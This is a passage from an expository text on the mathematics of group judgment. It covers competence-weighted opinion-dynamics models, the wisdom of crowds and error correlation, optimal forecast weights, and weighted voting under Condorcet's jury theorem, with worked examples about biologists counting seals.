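Vellucci and Zanella simulate the smooth and reversed rules with 20 members. Ten have scores between 0.75 and 1 and start with opinions between −1 and −0.75. The other ten have scores between 0 and 0.25 and start with opinions between 0.75 and 1. With fixed scores, the final-weight formula applied to the average member of each set of ten gives a consensus under the smooth rule of about −0.31 for c = 1, −0.83 for c = 5 and −0.87 for c = 10. Under the reversed rule, the values are the same but positive.

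### How well the reversed rule fits equality bias

The experiments that inspired both papers found that people gave a partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, whatever the difference in competence. This behavior is much closer to the equal-influence rule, under which n competent members keep n/(n + m) of the final weight, than to the reversed rule, under which they lose nearly all of it. With c = 5 and a gap of 0.75, the reversed rule makes the competent member move toward the other about 43 times as readily as the other moves toward the competent member.

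Vellucci and Zanella write that R should be close to 1 when two members' competences differ appreciably, but they don't specify which of the two is listening. A rule that matched this description would be symmetric, so both members would move toward each other at the same rate and the group would end at its plain average. Their formula, however, is close to 1 only for the more competent member.

In one remark, Vellucci and Zanella associate competence with a readiness to listen to other people and value their opinions, which might justify the reversed rule on other grounds. If they are right, competent people do move more. But this justification is about open-mindedness, and it fits poorly with the maximum-competence rule, in which the most competent person listens to nobody.

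The theorem describes what would happen if less competent members had more influence than more competent ones. The equality bias found in experiments supports only the weaker conclusion that the group ends near its plain average.

### Misperceived competence

Pareschi and colleagues represent equality bias in another way, which seems to me closer to the psychology. They keep the smooth rule but replace every score x with a perceived score Φ(x), so that the rate becomes R(Φ(xᵢ), Φ(xⱼ)). People misjudge their own competence, and their partners take them at their own estimate. The function is

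Φ(x) = x × (a₁/(x + a₂) + a₃ exp(−h(x − a₄)²)).

The first term rises with x but levels off, so highly competent people underrate themselves. The second adds a bump near a₄, where weaker members overrate themselves. The shape imitates the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that poor performers tend to overestimate how well they did compared with others, while strong performers slightly underestimate it. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to interpret and measure the effect.

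In the simulations, a₁ is 0.9 and a true score of 0.5 is perceived correctly. If the bump has faded by that score, a₂ must be about 0.4. A member with a true score of 1 then has a perceived score of only 0.64, and perceived scores in that part of the curve never exceed 0.9.

The derivation of the final weights still holds with Φ(x) in place of x, so for fixed competence the weights are proportional to exp(cΦ(x)). As long as Φ rises from the weaker members to the stronger ones, misperception narrows the perceived gap, and the stronger members keep more than an equal share of the weight but less than they would have had if competence were perceived accurately. If the bump lifts weaker members above stronger ones in perceived competence, the order of their weights reverses. With c = 10, a perceived lead of 0.1 gives a weaker member 2.7 times the stronger one's final weight.

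Both effects appear in Pareschi and colleagues' first test. In Test 1A, a competent group and a less competent group of equal size start with the opposed opinions used in Vellucci and Zanella's simulations. The steepness is 10. Under the equal-influence rule, the average stays near zero, where it began. The smooth rule moves the group toward the competent side. The researchers then add misperception at two strengths. Both leave the group well short of where the smooth rule takes it, and the stronger one can leave it farther from the competent members' view than if its members had ignored competence and followed the equal-influence rule.

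Test 1B repeats the simulation with groups of unequal size, but the paper is inconsistent about which group is larger. In the text, the competent outnumber the others five to one, but a figure caption gives the reverse ratio. The caption fits the results better, because Pareschi and colleagues report that even the smooth rule may let the group drift toward the less competent side, which would be strange if the more competent side were also larger.

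The drift is more likely to come from the gap in competence shrinking during the simulation, as members' competence changes while they talk, than from the number of less competent people alone. With five less competent people for each competent one, a steepness of 10 and a fixed gap of 0.75, the competent would keep 99.7 per cent of the final weight. With a gap of 0.25, they would keep 71 per cent.

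### Learning, the correct answer and closed minds

In Pareschi and colleagues' model, people forget some of what they know, learn from those they meet and absorb some competence from their surroundings. With the constant rates used in most of the tests, everyone's expected score approaches the same average of 0.5, so those who start out as experts gradually lose their lead. Vellucci and Zanella leave out forgetting, and in their model only the less competent of two people learns from the other. Ten experts who each teach at a rate of 0.01 would shrink the average gap between the classes from 0.75 to about 0.28 over their simulation. With c = 1, this moves the predicted consensus from −0.31 to about −0.26. The experts lose some influence by teaching their colleagues, because the colleagues become more competent while still holding opinions they formed earlier. Mastroeni, Vellucci and Naldi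 (2017), in *Individual Competence Evolution Under Equality Bias*, followed up with a model of how competence changes when less competent people can have an undue influence. The scores oscillated as they slowly approached a steady state.

In Pareschi and colleagues' second test, people with scores above 0.3 are also pulled toward the correct answer, −1. The average opinion then converges on −1 under all the rules, and misperception affects only how quickly it gets there. The pull works like an extra member who knows the answer and never changes their mind. That member ends up with all of the final weight, so the group is right without recovering any real member's starting opinion. Hegselmann and Krause had earlier studied a similar pull in a model where people average only opinions within a fixed distance of their own. If everyone in that model feels the pull, however weakly, everyone reaches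 the truth. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that those who feel it reach the truth even when others do not feel it. *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) explains that the others may not reach it, since they follow the truth-seekers only if their opinions are close enough.

The third test in the 2016 paper also lets people listen only to opinions within a certain distance of their own, but that distance depends on competence. A much less competent person listens to a more competent one whose opinion is up to 0.5 away, while the more competent person hardly listens at all. Pareschi and colleagues justify this test by saying that competent people are more open to dialogue, but their formula makes competent people less open. The three initial groups became two clusters, each following its own most competent members. Misperception then shifted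 both clusters toward their less competent members. Changing the steepness cannot bring about recovery here, because the best member's opinion never reaches people whose own opinions are too far from it and from those of everyone who might pass it on.

### Later models

Several later models combine competence with influence, but few have been used to test whether the group settles on its most competent member's opinion. In *Spreading of fake news, competence, and learning* (2021), a false story spreads through a population like an infectious disease, and its effect on people depends on their competence, which changes as they learn and interact. *From agent-based models to the macroscopic description of fake-news spread* (2022) simplifies that model because the full equations were too complex to fit to data. In both models, people either believe and pass on a story or do not, so there is no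 average opinion to compare with an expert's.

*The role of conformity in opinion dynamics modelling with multiple social circles* (2024) uses a model closer to the gap-based rules. Each person has an authority score between 0 and 1, and when two people interact, the model compares their scores with each other and with the neighbourhood average. Authority here includes a respected position as well as knowledge, so a group could defer to someone who isn't its most competent member.

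*The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulates a social network of 1,500 people. The experts in it all hold the same opinion and never change it, while ordinary users keep averaging. Some experts put "Dr." before their names, and the weights that users give experts come from an online experiment on trust. By the reasoning behind the recovery condition, the "Dr." title cannot affect a user's final opinion as long as the weights stay fixed. Anyone whom at least one expert reaches, directly or through others, ends at the experts' opinion. The "Dr." title can only make this happen sooner, which may matter a good deal on a platform where people leave before their opinions settle.

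All of these models take the scores as given. In *Dynamic Models of Appraisal Networks Explaining Collective Learning*, Mei, Friedkin and colleagues (2016) instead model a team that learns who is skilled. The team divides each task according to how its members rate one another, using the same eigenvector calculation that gives the final weights in DeGroot's model. Members who do better than the part of the team's work they can observe rate themselves higher and the others lower, and those who do worse do the reverse. In the fullest version of the model, members also influence one another's ratings. Mei and colleagues prove that everybody's ratings then converge on the members' true relative skills if the initial ratings connect the whole team and there is at least one member whose work everyone can compare with their own, directly or through a chain of others. Each member's share of the work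 becomes proportional to their skill. The best member gets the largest share but not all of it, so a team that used these shares to weight opinions would not recover that member's view. It would also need regular feedback on performance, which a group deciding a single question does not have.

Research on teams of language models also uses the smooth rule's exponential weights. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) analyses teams whose final answer is a weighted mixture of the members' first answers. Under one rule in the paper, each weight is proportional to exp(βC), where β corresponds to the steepness c and C is a model's confidence, measured by how far it concentrates its probability on few answers. In experiments with teams of five, a model's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than its absolute confidence did.

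Unlike a fixed score, a model's confidence varies from question to question, and the best-informed model can vary with it. Bause and colleagues prove that a team beats its best single member if two gains together exceed one loss. The team gains from letting different models lead on different questions and from mixing answers that differ. It loses accuracy when weight goes to a model that is not the most competent on the question. When models are confidently wrong, this loss grows, and a steeper rule increases it further.

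## Numerical estimates: when the average is more accurate than the best member

The plain average of the three biologists' counts is exactly as accurate as Ruth's count because Omar's and Lena's typical errors are twice as large as hers and all three errors are independent. If either fact changes, the average usually becomes more or less accurate than Ruth's count. The limits on when averaging helps are easiest to work out for two people.

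Suppose the better member of a pair has a typical error of σ and the worse one has a typical error of kσ. Neither leans high or low. Their *error correlation* ρ measures how far they tend to err in the same direction, from −1 to 1, and independent errors have a correlation of 0. Over many estimates, the product of the two errors averages ρkσ². Independence made this product average zero in the earlier calculations. In general the variance of the plain average is

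(σ² + k²σ² + 2ρkσ²)/4.

The average beats the better member if this is less than σ², which requires k² + 2ρk − 3 to be negative. For positive k, that means

k < −ρ + √(ρ² + 3).

| Error correlation ρ | The average beats the better member if k is below |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same limit for independent errors in terms of variances. The average and the better estimate are equally accurate when one variance is three times the other, which is a ratio of 1.73 between the standard deviations. When errors are strongly correlated, averaging cancels little of the error, so even a slightly worse partner makes the average less accurate than the better estimate alone.

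Ruth and Omar have an error ratio of 2, so on their own they would do worse by averaging than by using Ruth's figure. Their average has a variance of 125, compared with her 100. Lena brings the variance down to 100, and a fourth biologist as imprecise as she is would bring it down to 81. For one best member and M others who all have an error ratio of k, the variance of the average is (1 + Mk²)σ²/(M + 1)² if the errors are independent. This is less than σ² when Mk² is less than (M + 1)² − 1, which equals M(M + 2). The average therefore beats the best member if

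k < √(M + 2).

When members' errors are independent and unbiased, the average can be more accurate than the best member even if the others are much less accurate. If the others are equally good, the standard deviation of their errors can be up to about 3.5 times the best member's when there are 10 others, and about 10 times when there are 99. If the others are not equally good, the average is more accurate than the best member when the mean of all the members' error variances is less than the best member's variance times the size of the group.

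Correlated errors limit how much accuracy a group can gain by adding members. The squared error of an average of n opinions includes n squared individual errors, each weighted by 1/n², and their total soon becomes negligible as n grows. It also includes almost n² products of two different members' errors, with the same weight, and these remain significant when the errors are positively correlated. If every pair of members has the same positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average approaches ρk²σ² as the group grows, so even a very large group is more accurate than its best member only if k is below 1/√ρ. If the correlation between any two biologists' errors were 0.25, k would have to be below 2, and no number of colleagues like Omar and Lena would make the average more accurate than Ruth.

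Negatively correlated errors are better than independent ones because they tend to cancel. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) finds that a crowd gains most over its individual members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so adding a less skilled person who errs differently can help more than adding another skilled one. But large groups can't have much negative correlation. If two people err in opposite directions, a third must err in the same direction as one of them. If all pairs in a group of n have the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 people.

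### Opinions on both sides of the truth

Variances describe the long run. On a single occasion, how much averaging helps depends largely on whether the opinions fall on both sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. On the day when there were 500 seals, Ruth said 508 and Omar said 470, so they bracketed the truth. Their average of 489 was off by 11 seals, while their individual errors of 8 and 30 averaged 19. Lena said 525, so she and Ruth were both too high. Their average of 516.5 was off by 16.5, exactly the mean of their errors of 8 and 25.

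The average of two estimates is never further from the truth than the estimates are on average, and it is closer when they bracket the truth, meaning one is too high and the other too low. In experiments by Larrick and Soll, many people wrongly concluded that averaging is only as accurate as the average judge. Fewer people made this mistake when the experimenters made the bracketing easier to see.

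Bracketing does not guarantee that the average is more accurate than the better person's estimate. Ruth and Omar's average of 489 is further from the truth than Ruth's 508, because Omar's estimate was almost four times as far from the truth as hers. Averaging Ruth's estimate with another person's improves on hers only if that person is on her side of the truth and closer to it, or on the opposite side and less than three times as far away as she is.

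Two people's estimates are more likely to bracket the truth when their errors are independent, as *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* points out. If the errors are normally distributed and neither person is biased, the estimates bracket the truth half the time when the errors are independent, a third of the time when their correlation is 0.5, and about a fifth of the time when it is 0.8.

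### The spread of opinions

The rule about squared errors that Pilgrim and Becker used holds exactly on every occasion, for any number of people. Rearranged, it becomes:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread of opinions.

The spread is the mean squared difference between the members' opinions and their average. The rule holds because each member's error is the group's error plus that member's difference from the average. Squaring this sum gives the group's squared error, the squared difference and a cross-product. The differences add up to zero, so the cross-products cancel when averaged over the members. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, derives the rule from Pythagoras' theorem. The rule is often called the diversity prediction theorem, a name associated with the social scientist Scott Page.

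On the day the biologists' estimates averaged 501, their mean squared error was about 529.7 and the spread was about 528.7. Subtracting the spread leaves 1, the squared error of the average. On the day they said 497, 530 and 515, the mean squared error was 378 and the spread was 182. The average was off by 14 seals, so its squared error was 196, compared with 9 for Ruth's estimate.

Because the spread is never negative, the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the members' mean squared error. But the average is more accurate than the best member only if the spread exceeds the difference between the members' mean squared error and hers. In the long run, the biologists' mean squared error is 300, which is 200 more than Ruth's, and the spread also averages 200, so the group's average is exactly as accurate as Ruth. When a group has one excellent member and many poor ones,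 the spread can be large and still be much smaller than the gap between the mean squared error and the best member's.

The average may be less accurate than most of the members. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found a forecast of US economic output in which about 85 per cent of the 39 forecasters came closer than the average. Four forecasts were so far off that they pulled the average away from the others. They also made the members' mean squared error so large that the average's squared error was still well below it.

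Seeking out differing opinions does not necessarily make the average more accurate, even though the rule subtracts the spread. The spread and the individual errors depend on the same opinions, so changing the spread also changes the errors. If Lena had said 570 instead of 525 on the first day, the spread would have more than tripled, but the average would have been off by 16 seals instead of 1. In an example from Romaniega, the spread between two people rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and the squared error of their average grows more than fortyfold.

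Romaniega criticises Page for telling students in a lecture that a large collective error requires a small spread. The criticism is correct, because a large collective error requires only that the members' mean squared error be much larger than the spread. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns that choosing the people with the most diverse predictions makes even less sense than choosing the people with the most accurate ones.

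In the economic forecasts that Reia and Fontanari studied, a wider spread went with a less accurate average. The correlation was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter's output and 0.14 for forecasts a year ahead. Disagreement was partly a sign that output was hard to predict.

### A shared bias

So far we have assumed that no member tends to estimate too high or too low. A biased member's mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Averaging reduces the variance, but the bias of the average is the average of the members' biases. These biases cancel if half the members lean high and the other half lean low by the same amount, whereas adding members does not remove a bias they all share.

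Suppose Ruth, who is unbiased, counts seals with 99 other people whose counts scatter by 20 around their own long-run mean. If none of the 99 leaned, the average of all 100 counts would have a variance of about 4, far better than Ruth's 100. Now let each of the 99 count 15 seals too many on average. The bias of the group's average is 0.99 × 15, or 14.85, and its mean squared error is

14.85² + (100 + 99 × 400)/100² ≈ 224.

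The average is now less than half as accurate as Ruth by this measure, and it would get slightly worse if more people with the same bias joined. It is more accurate than she is only if the shared bias is below about 9.9 seals, just under her own typical error.

If Ruth shared this bias of 15 seals too many, her mean squared error would be 325 and the group's about 229. Both estimates would be bad, but the average would still be better, so a bias gives the best member an advantage only to the extent that this member is free of it. An expert who has learned to correct a common mistake may therefore be more accurate than the average of a large crowd, even if the expert's estimates vary as much as other people's.

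### How averages have compared with individuals

In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analysed 787 cards from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where people paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The entrants included butchers and farmers, some of them highly expert. Galton gave the ox's dressed weight as 1,198 pounds and the median, or middle guess, as 1,207 pounds. He preferred the median to the mean on the democratic principle of "one vote one value".

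Both numbers were mistakes. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through the surviving worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208, which was 11 pounds too high. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader wrote in about it, was 1,197 pounds, correct to the nearest pound.

The corrected data also show that the mean tied with the winning entry, rather than beating it as in the story that Bang and Frith retell. According to the worksheets, one person guessed exactly 1,197 pounds and nobody guessed 1,196 or 1,198, so the mean beat the other 786 entries. The median did much worse, with 40 entries ranked between it and the winning entry.

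Some luck was involved. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If they had been independent and unbiased, their mean would typically have missed by 62/√787, or 2.2 pounds, and would have been right to the nearest pound a little less than one time in five. The contest also doesn't show how the average compares with the best judge of cattle in the crowd, because one guess per person is not enough to identify that judge. By the √(M + 2) rule, a butcher would have beaten an unbiased crowd of that size in the long run only with a typical error less than 1/28 of everyone else's.

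Reia and Fontanari suspect that people remember cases like the ox because they turned out well. They examined 8,650 sets of forecasts from a long-running US survey of professional economists. They then replaced the economists with independent, unbiased simulated forecasters whose forecasts had the same variance.

| | Economists | Simulated forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average closer than every individual | 1.7% | 16.3% |
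| Average closer than most individuals | 66.8% | 99.8% |

The simulation shows how much the crowd's reputation depends on assuming that forecasters are independent and unbiased. About 85 per cent of the economists' averages missed by more than averages from such forecasters plausibly would have, and Reia and Fontanari conclude that many of the forecasts are biased. But correlated errors could produce the same result. When a recession surprises every economist, they all err in the same direction that quarter, even if none of them is biased over the decades.

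The figure of 1.7 per cent is also weak evidence about how the average compares with the best member, because it compares the average with whoever was closest on each forecast, often out of several dozen people. Even in the simulated crowds, the average was closer than every individual forecast only 16.3 per cent of the time, although in the long run it is more accurate than any single simulated forecaster.

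### The most accurate weights

A group that knows its members' typical errors can do better than the plain average by giving more weight to the more accurate members. If the errors are independent, the variance of a weighted average is the sum of the terms wᵢ²σᵢ², where wᵢ is member i's weight and σᵢ² is the variance of member i's error. Moving a tiny amount of weight from member j to member i raises this sum by 2wᵢσᵢ² per unit moved and lowers it by 2wⱼσⱼ². At the best weights, no such move reduces the variance, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for everyone. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ², the member's precision.

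For the biologists, these are the weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 that reduced the variance to about 67, a typical error of 8.2 seals. In general, the variance of the result is 1 divided by the sum of the precisions, so every additional independent member reduces it, even if only slightly. If Omar and Lena had typical errors of 100, weighting them correctly would reduce the variance only from 100 to 98.

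Correct weighting has the largest advantage over simpler methods when those methods are equally accurate. For a pair with an error ratio of 1.73, the plain average and the better member have the same variance, and the best weights reduce it by a quarter. Bednarik and Schultze prove that correct weighting of two independent, unbiased estimates is never less accurate than the plain average and always more accurate than choosing the better estimate. It requires knowing how large the errors are, and misjudging them can reduce accuracy by more than correct weighting would improve it.

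With the correct weights, a group can also benefit from a biased crowd. The average of the 99 people who count 15 seals too many has a mean squared error of about 229, against Ruth's 100. The best combination gives Ruth 70 per cent of the weight and the crowd 30 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent per person, and its mean squared error is about 70. If the group considered only the variances, it would give the crowd 96 per cent and end with a mean squared error of about 212. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted combination is almost always preferable to picking the single best member, even when members are biased, unless the group can be sure who that member is. In this example, the best combination is more accurate than Ruth alone even if the group is sure that she is the best member.

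The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for correlated errors in 1969. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and D. J. Reid with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally. For a pair, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate the result, the best weight for the first member is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

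With independent errors, this reduces to precision weighting. As the correlation ρ between the errors rises, the worse member's weight falls, and it reaches zero when ρ equals 1/k, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger one.

Ruth and Omar reach this point at a correlation of 0.5. Suppose Omar reads Ruth's count before giving his own, and his figure is hers plus an independent error of about 17 seals. His typical error is still 20, because 10² + 17.3² is about 400, and his errors now have a correlation of 0.5 with hers. His figure adds no information about the seals to hers. Even when it is higher, that doesn't suggest hers was too low, so the group should ignore his figure. Radchenko and colleagues explain the zero weight with the same construction, in which the worse forecast equals the better one plus noise.

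The plain average becomes less accurate than the better member long before the worse member's estimate stops being useful. At a correlation of 0.5, this happens when the error ratio reaches 1.30, but giving the worse member some weight still improves accuracy until the ratio reaches 2.

In larger groups, the most accurate weighted average is the best member's own opinion when, for every other member, the correlation between their errors and the best member's errors equals the best member's typical error divided by that other member's typical error. The others' disagreements with the best member then don't help predict the direction in which the best member is wrong.

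### Negative weights

If the correlation is higher still, the formula gives the worse member a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8, Ruth's weight is 4/3 and Omar's is −1/3. If she says 508 and he says 520, the combined estimate is 504, which is lower than either figure. Omar tends to make the same errors as Ruth, but larger, so when he is well above her, both of them are probably too high. At a correlation of 1, if Omar's error were always exactly twice Ruth's, doubling her figure and subtracting his would give the true number every time. If there were 500 seals and she said 508 and he said 516, the result would be 1,016 − 516, or 500.

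Radchenko and colleagues show that negative weights typically appear when forecasts are highly correlated, and that the best weights are most unstable when the forecasts are also about equally accurate. At a correlation of 0.95, two equally accurate members should each get half the weight. If one member's typical error is 10 per cent larger, that member's best weight drops to about −0.38. Small mistakes in measuring the errors can therefore change the best weights greatly, and forecasters usually set negative weights to zero.

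A group that only averages cannot use negative weights. In DeGroot's model and under the gap-based influence rules, members move toward other people's opinions and never away from them. So when the correlation in a pair is 1/k or higher, the most accurate result the pair can reach is the better member's opinion.

### How steep an influence rule should be

Under the smooth influence rule, final weights are proportional to exp(cx), where x is a member's score. If each score is the logarithm of the member's precision, a steepness c of 1 gives the best weights for independent errors. A steeper rule moves the group closer to full deference, where the best member has all the weight. Full deference is never the most accurate choice when errors are independent. Shifting a small share ε of the weight from the best member to the others reduces the best member's contribution to the variance by a proportion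 of about 2ε, while the others add only terms in ε². The total variance therefore falls when ε is small enough, however imprecise the others are.

When scores are on some other scale, the most accurate steepness for two levels of competence is the logarithm of the ratio of their variances, divided by the gap in scores. This formula can be used to check the values chosen in simulations. Pareschi and colleagues use a steepness of 10, and their competent and less competent groups start with an average gap of about 0.75. For independent errors, that steepness is the most accurate only if the less competent members' typical error is about 43 times the competent members'. A steepness of 5 would suit an error ratio of 6.5. If the ratio were 2, as it is for Ruth and Omar, the most accurate steepness would be about 1.8.

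Positive correlation between members' errors justifies giving even more weight to the higher-scoring member. The table applies the Bates–Granger formula to Ruth and Omar, setting each person's score to the logarithm of their precision.

| Error correlation | Ruth's best weight | Steepness that produces it | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 43 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 94 |
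| 0.4 | 0.94 | 2 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no limit | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.4, Omar's opinion adds so little that deferring fully to Ruth would raise the variance by only about 1 per cent. At 0.5 and above, the maximum-competence rule is the most accurate influence rule the pair could follow.

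## Votes: weights for voters of unequal competence

A vote carries less information than an estimate. Someone who is almost undecided casts the same vote as someone who is certain, so the precision weights for estimates do not apply to votes. Each member has some probability p of voting for the correct answer.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all voters have the same probability p of being right and vote independently. If p is above 0.5, the majority in a group with an odd number of voters is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below 0.5, its accuracy approaches 0. O'Leary (2013) tabulates the effect in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time with three voters and 90.1 per cent with nine.

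Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, report that the result extends to voters of unequal competence, with the group's average competence replacing p. If the average stays above 0.5 by a fixed margin, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, however unevenly competence is spread. If the average is exactly 0.5, a large group's accuracy can lie anywhere between 0.39 and 0.61.

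Among n voters with average competence p̄, the number of correct votes exceeds half by n(p̄ − ½) on average, with a standard deviation of at most √n/2. If p̄ stays above ½ by a fixed margin, this surplus grows faster than the standard deviation as n increases, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right. The same happens if p̄ falls towards ½, provided that √n × (p̄ − ½) grows without limit. In 1998 Daniel Berend and Jacob Paroush showed that, except when more than half the voters never err, the theorem holds exactly when the ratio of the surplus to the standard deviation grows without limit.

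### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for small groups

The jury theorem describes what happens as a group grows, but the majority's accuracy can improve slowly. If 10,001 voters are each right 50.5 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 84 per cent of the time, less often than a single voter who is right 90 per cent of the time.

It takes many voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time to match one who is right 90 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time with three voters, 75.3 per cent with 11 and 82.6 per cent with 21, and it passes 90 per cent with 41.

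In a small group, average competence does not determine whether the majority is better than a coin toss. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one voter who is always right and two who are each right 28 per cent of the time. Their average competence is 52 per cent, but the majority is right only 48 per cent of the time, because the two weak voters outvote the perfect one whenever both are wrong.

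Two groups of three show that the majority can fall on either side of the best member.

| Competences | Best member alone | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.792 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.826 |

As with the three doctors, adding the probabilities of the two ways a majority can be right gives 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 for the first group and 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.49 for the second.

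Grofman and colleagues also summarise an older calculation of the group size at which the majority and the best member are equally accurate. It assumes that competences follow a bell curve that narrows as the group grows. For an average competence of 0.55, the break-even size is about 35. The majority seems to do better in groups larger than this, although the printed summary has it doing better in smaller ones. With 11 members, for example, the best one would be right about 79 per cent of the time and the majority about 63 per cent.

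### Deriving the best weights

A group that knows its members' competences can do better than simple majority voting. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely before anyone votes, and voter i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct. A vote for A then has probability pᵢ if A is correct and 1 − pᵢ if B is correct. By Bayes' rule, that vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor.

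Independence means that the group can simply multiply the factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds of A) = Σ vᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where vᵢ is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. The group should choose A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. It then always picks the more probable answer, and no other rule can be right more often. The *log-odds weight* of a voter is ln(p/(1 − p)).

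| Competence p | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

Someone who is right 40 per cent of the time has a weight of −0.41. Their votes are as informative as those of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, but the group has to count each one as a vote for the other option.

Shapley and Grofman brought this result into the theory of voting, as did Nitzan and Paroush independently. Grofman and colleagues trace it to earlier work, such as William Pierce's 1961 dissertation on making digital systems more reliable. Shapley and Grofman found it counterintuitive that a voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence. The voter's power to change the outcome, however, depends on everyone else's weights.

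In one example, five voters have competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either strong voter alone is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for a simple majority of all five and 92.7 per cent for a vote with log-odds weights. Under those weights, the two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree, and otherwise the majority of the other three breaks the tie. Any weights that produce this pattern work equally well, so the group doesn't have to know the competences exactly.

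If one answer is more likely from the start, the sum of weighted votes also includes its prior log-odds. By O'Leary's figures, if an answer has a prior probability of 30 per cent, a vote for it by someone who is right 70 per cent of the time raises its probability only to 50 per cent. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) extends the analysis to decision makers with preferences or biases, for whom the best rule may require more than a simple majority.

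### When the best voter should decide alone

Under the *single-expert rule*, the group adopts the best member's vote and ignores the others. If all competences are at least 0.5, this is the most accurate rule when the best member's log-odds weight exceeds the sum of everyone else's. The others then cannot outweigh the best member even if they all vote the other way. Equivalently, the best member's odds, p/(1 − p), must exceed the product of the others' odds.

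A voter with a competence of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. Two colleagues at 0.6 have odds of 1.5 to 1 each, or 2.25 to 1 together, so the best member should decide alone. If the best member is at 0.8 and the two colleagues are at 0.7, the best member's odds are 4 to 1 and the colleagues' joint odds are about 5.4 to 1. When both colleagues disagree with the best member, they are more likely to be right, so majority rule is best.

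For the three doctors who were right 90, 75 and 75 per cent of the time, following the best doctor is exactly as accurate as taking a majority vote, because the best doctor's odds of being right (9) equal the product of the other two doctors' odds (3 × 3).

A small improvement in a weak member can therefore change which rule is best. In Shapley and Grofman's group with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the strongest voter should decide alone. If the weakest voter's competence rises to 0.65, majority rule becomes best, with an accuracy of about 72 per cent.

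A weak member's vote can only reverse the group's verdict or leave it unchanged, so it may deserve no weight, whereas an independent, unbiased estimate deserves some.

The table adds voters with a competence of 0.6 to a single expert with a competence of 0.9.

| Others at 0.6 | Expert alone | Majority | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
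| 10 | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.906 |
| 20 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.923 |
| 32 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.942 |

The expert can gain from listening to as few as six colleagues, but only when all six disagree with the expert. Under majority rule, it takes 32 colleagues for the group to do better than the expert alone.

### Adding less competent members

Many groups can choose whom to admit, though few can choose their voting weights freely. In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman (1984) examine when a newcomer makes a majority more accurate. They prove that if nobody's competence is below 0.5, a group's majority is at least as accurate as its average member and its median member. Someone who joins a group whose average competence exceeds their own therefore does better by accepting its majority decision than by deciding alone. The theorem does not guarantee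 that the group's best member also does better by accepting the majority decision.

A newcomer who is more competent than a group's average member can still make its majority less accurate. In one of Feld and Grofman's counterexamples, two members are always right and a third guesses, so the majority is always right. Adding a newcomer who is right 90 per cent of the time lowers the majority's accuracy to 97.5 per cent, because the group can now tie and must then toss a coin. Feld and Grofman prove that a newcomer always helps if they are more accurate than the group's majority.

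Less competent people can help too. In a group with an even number of members, one more voter can change the result only by breaking a tie, so anyone who is right more often than a coin toss makes the group more likely to be right.

Adding two people to an odd-numbered group is riskier. Suppose the existing members all have competence p and the two newcomers have competence q. The newcomers can reverse the verdict only if both oppose a majority that leads by one vote. The other votes cancel out, so a one-vote lead is as strong as the evidence of a single member. The newcomers therefore improve the group if

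2 ln(q/(1 − q)) > ln(p/(1 − p)).

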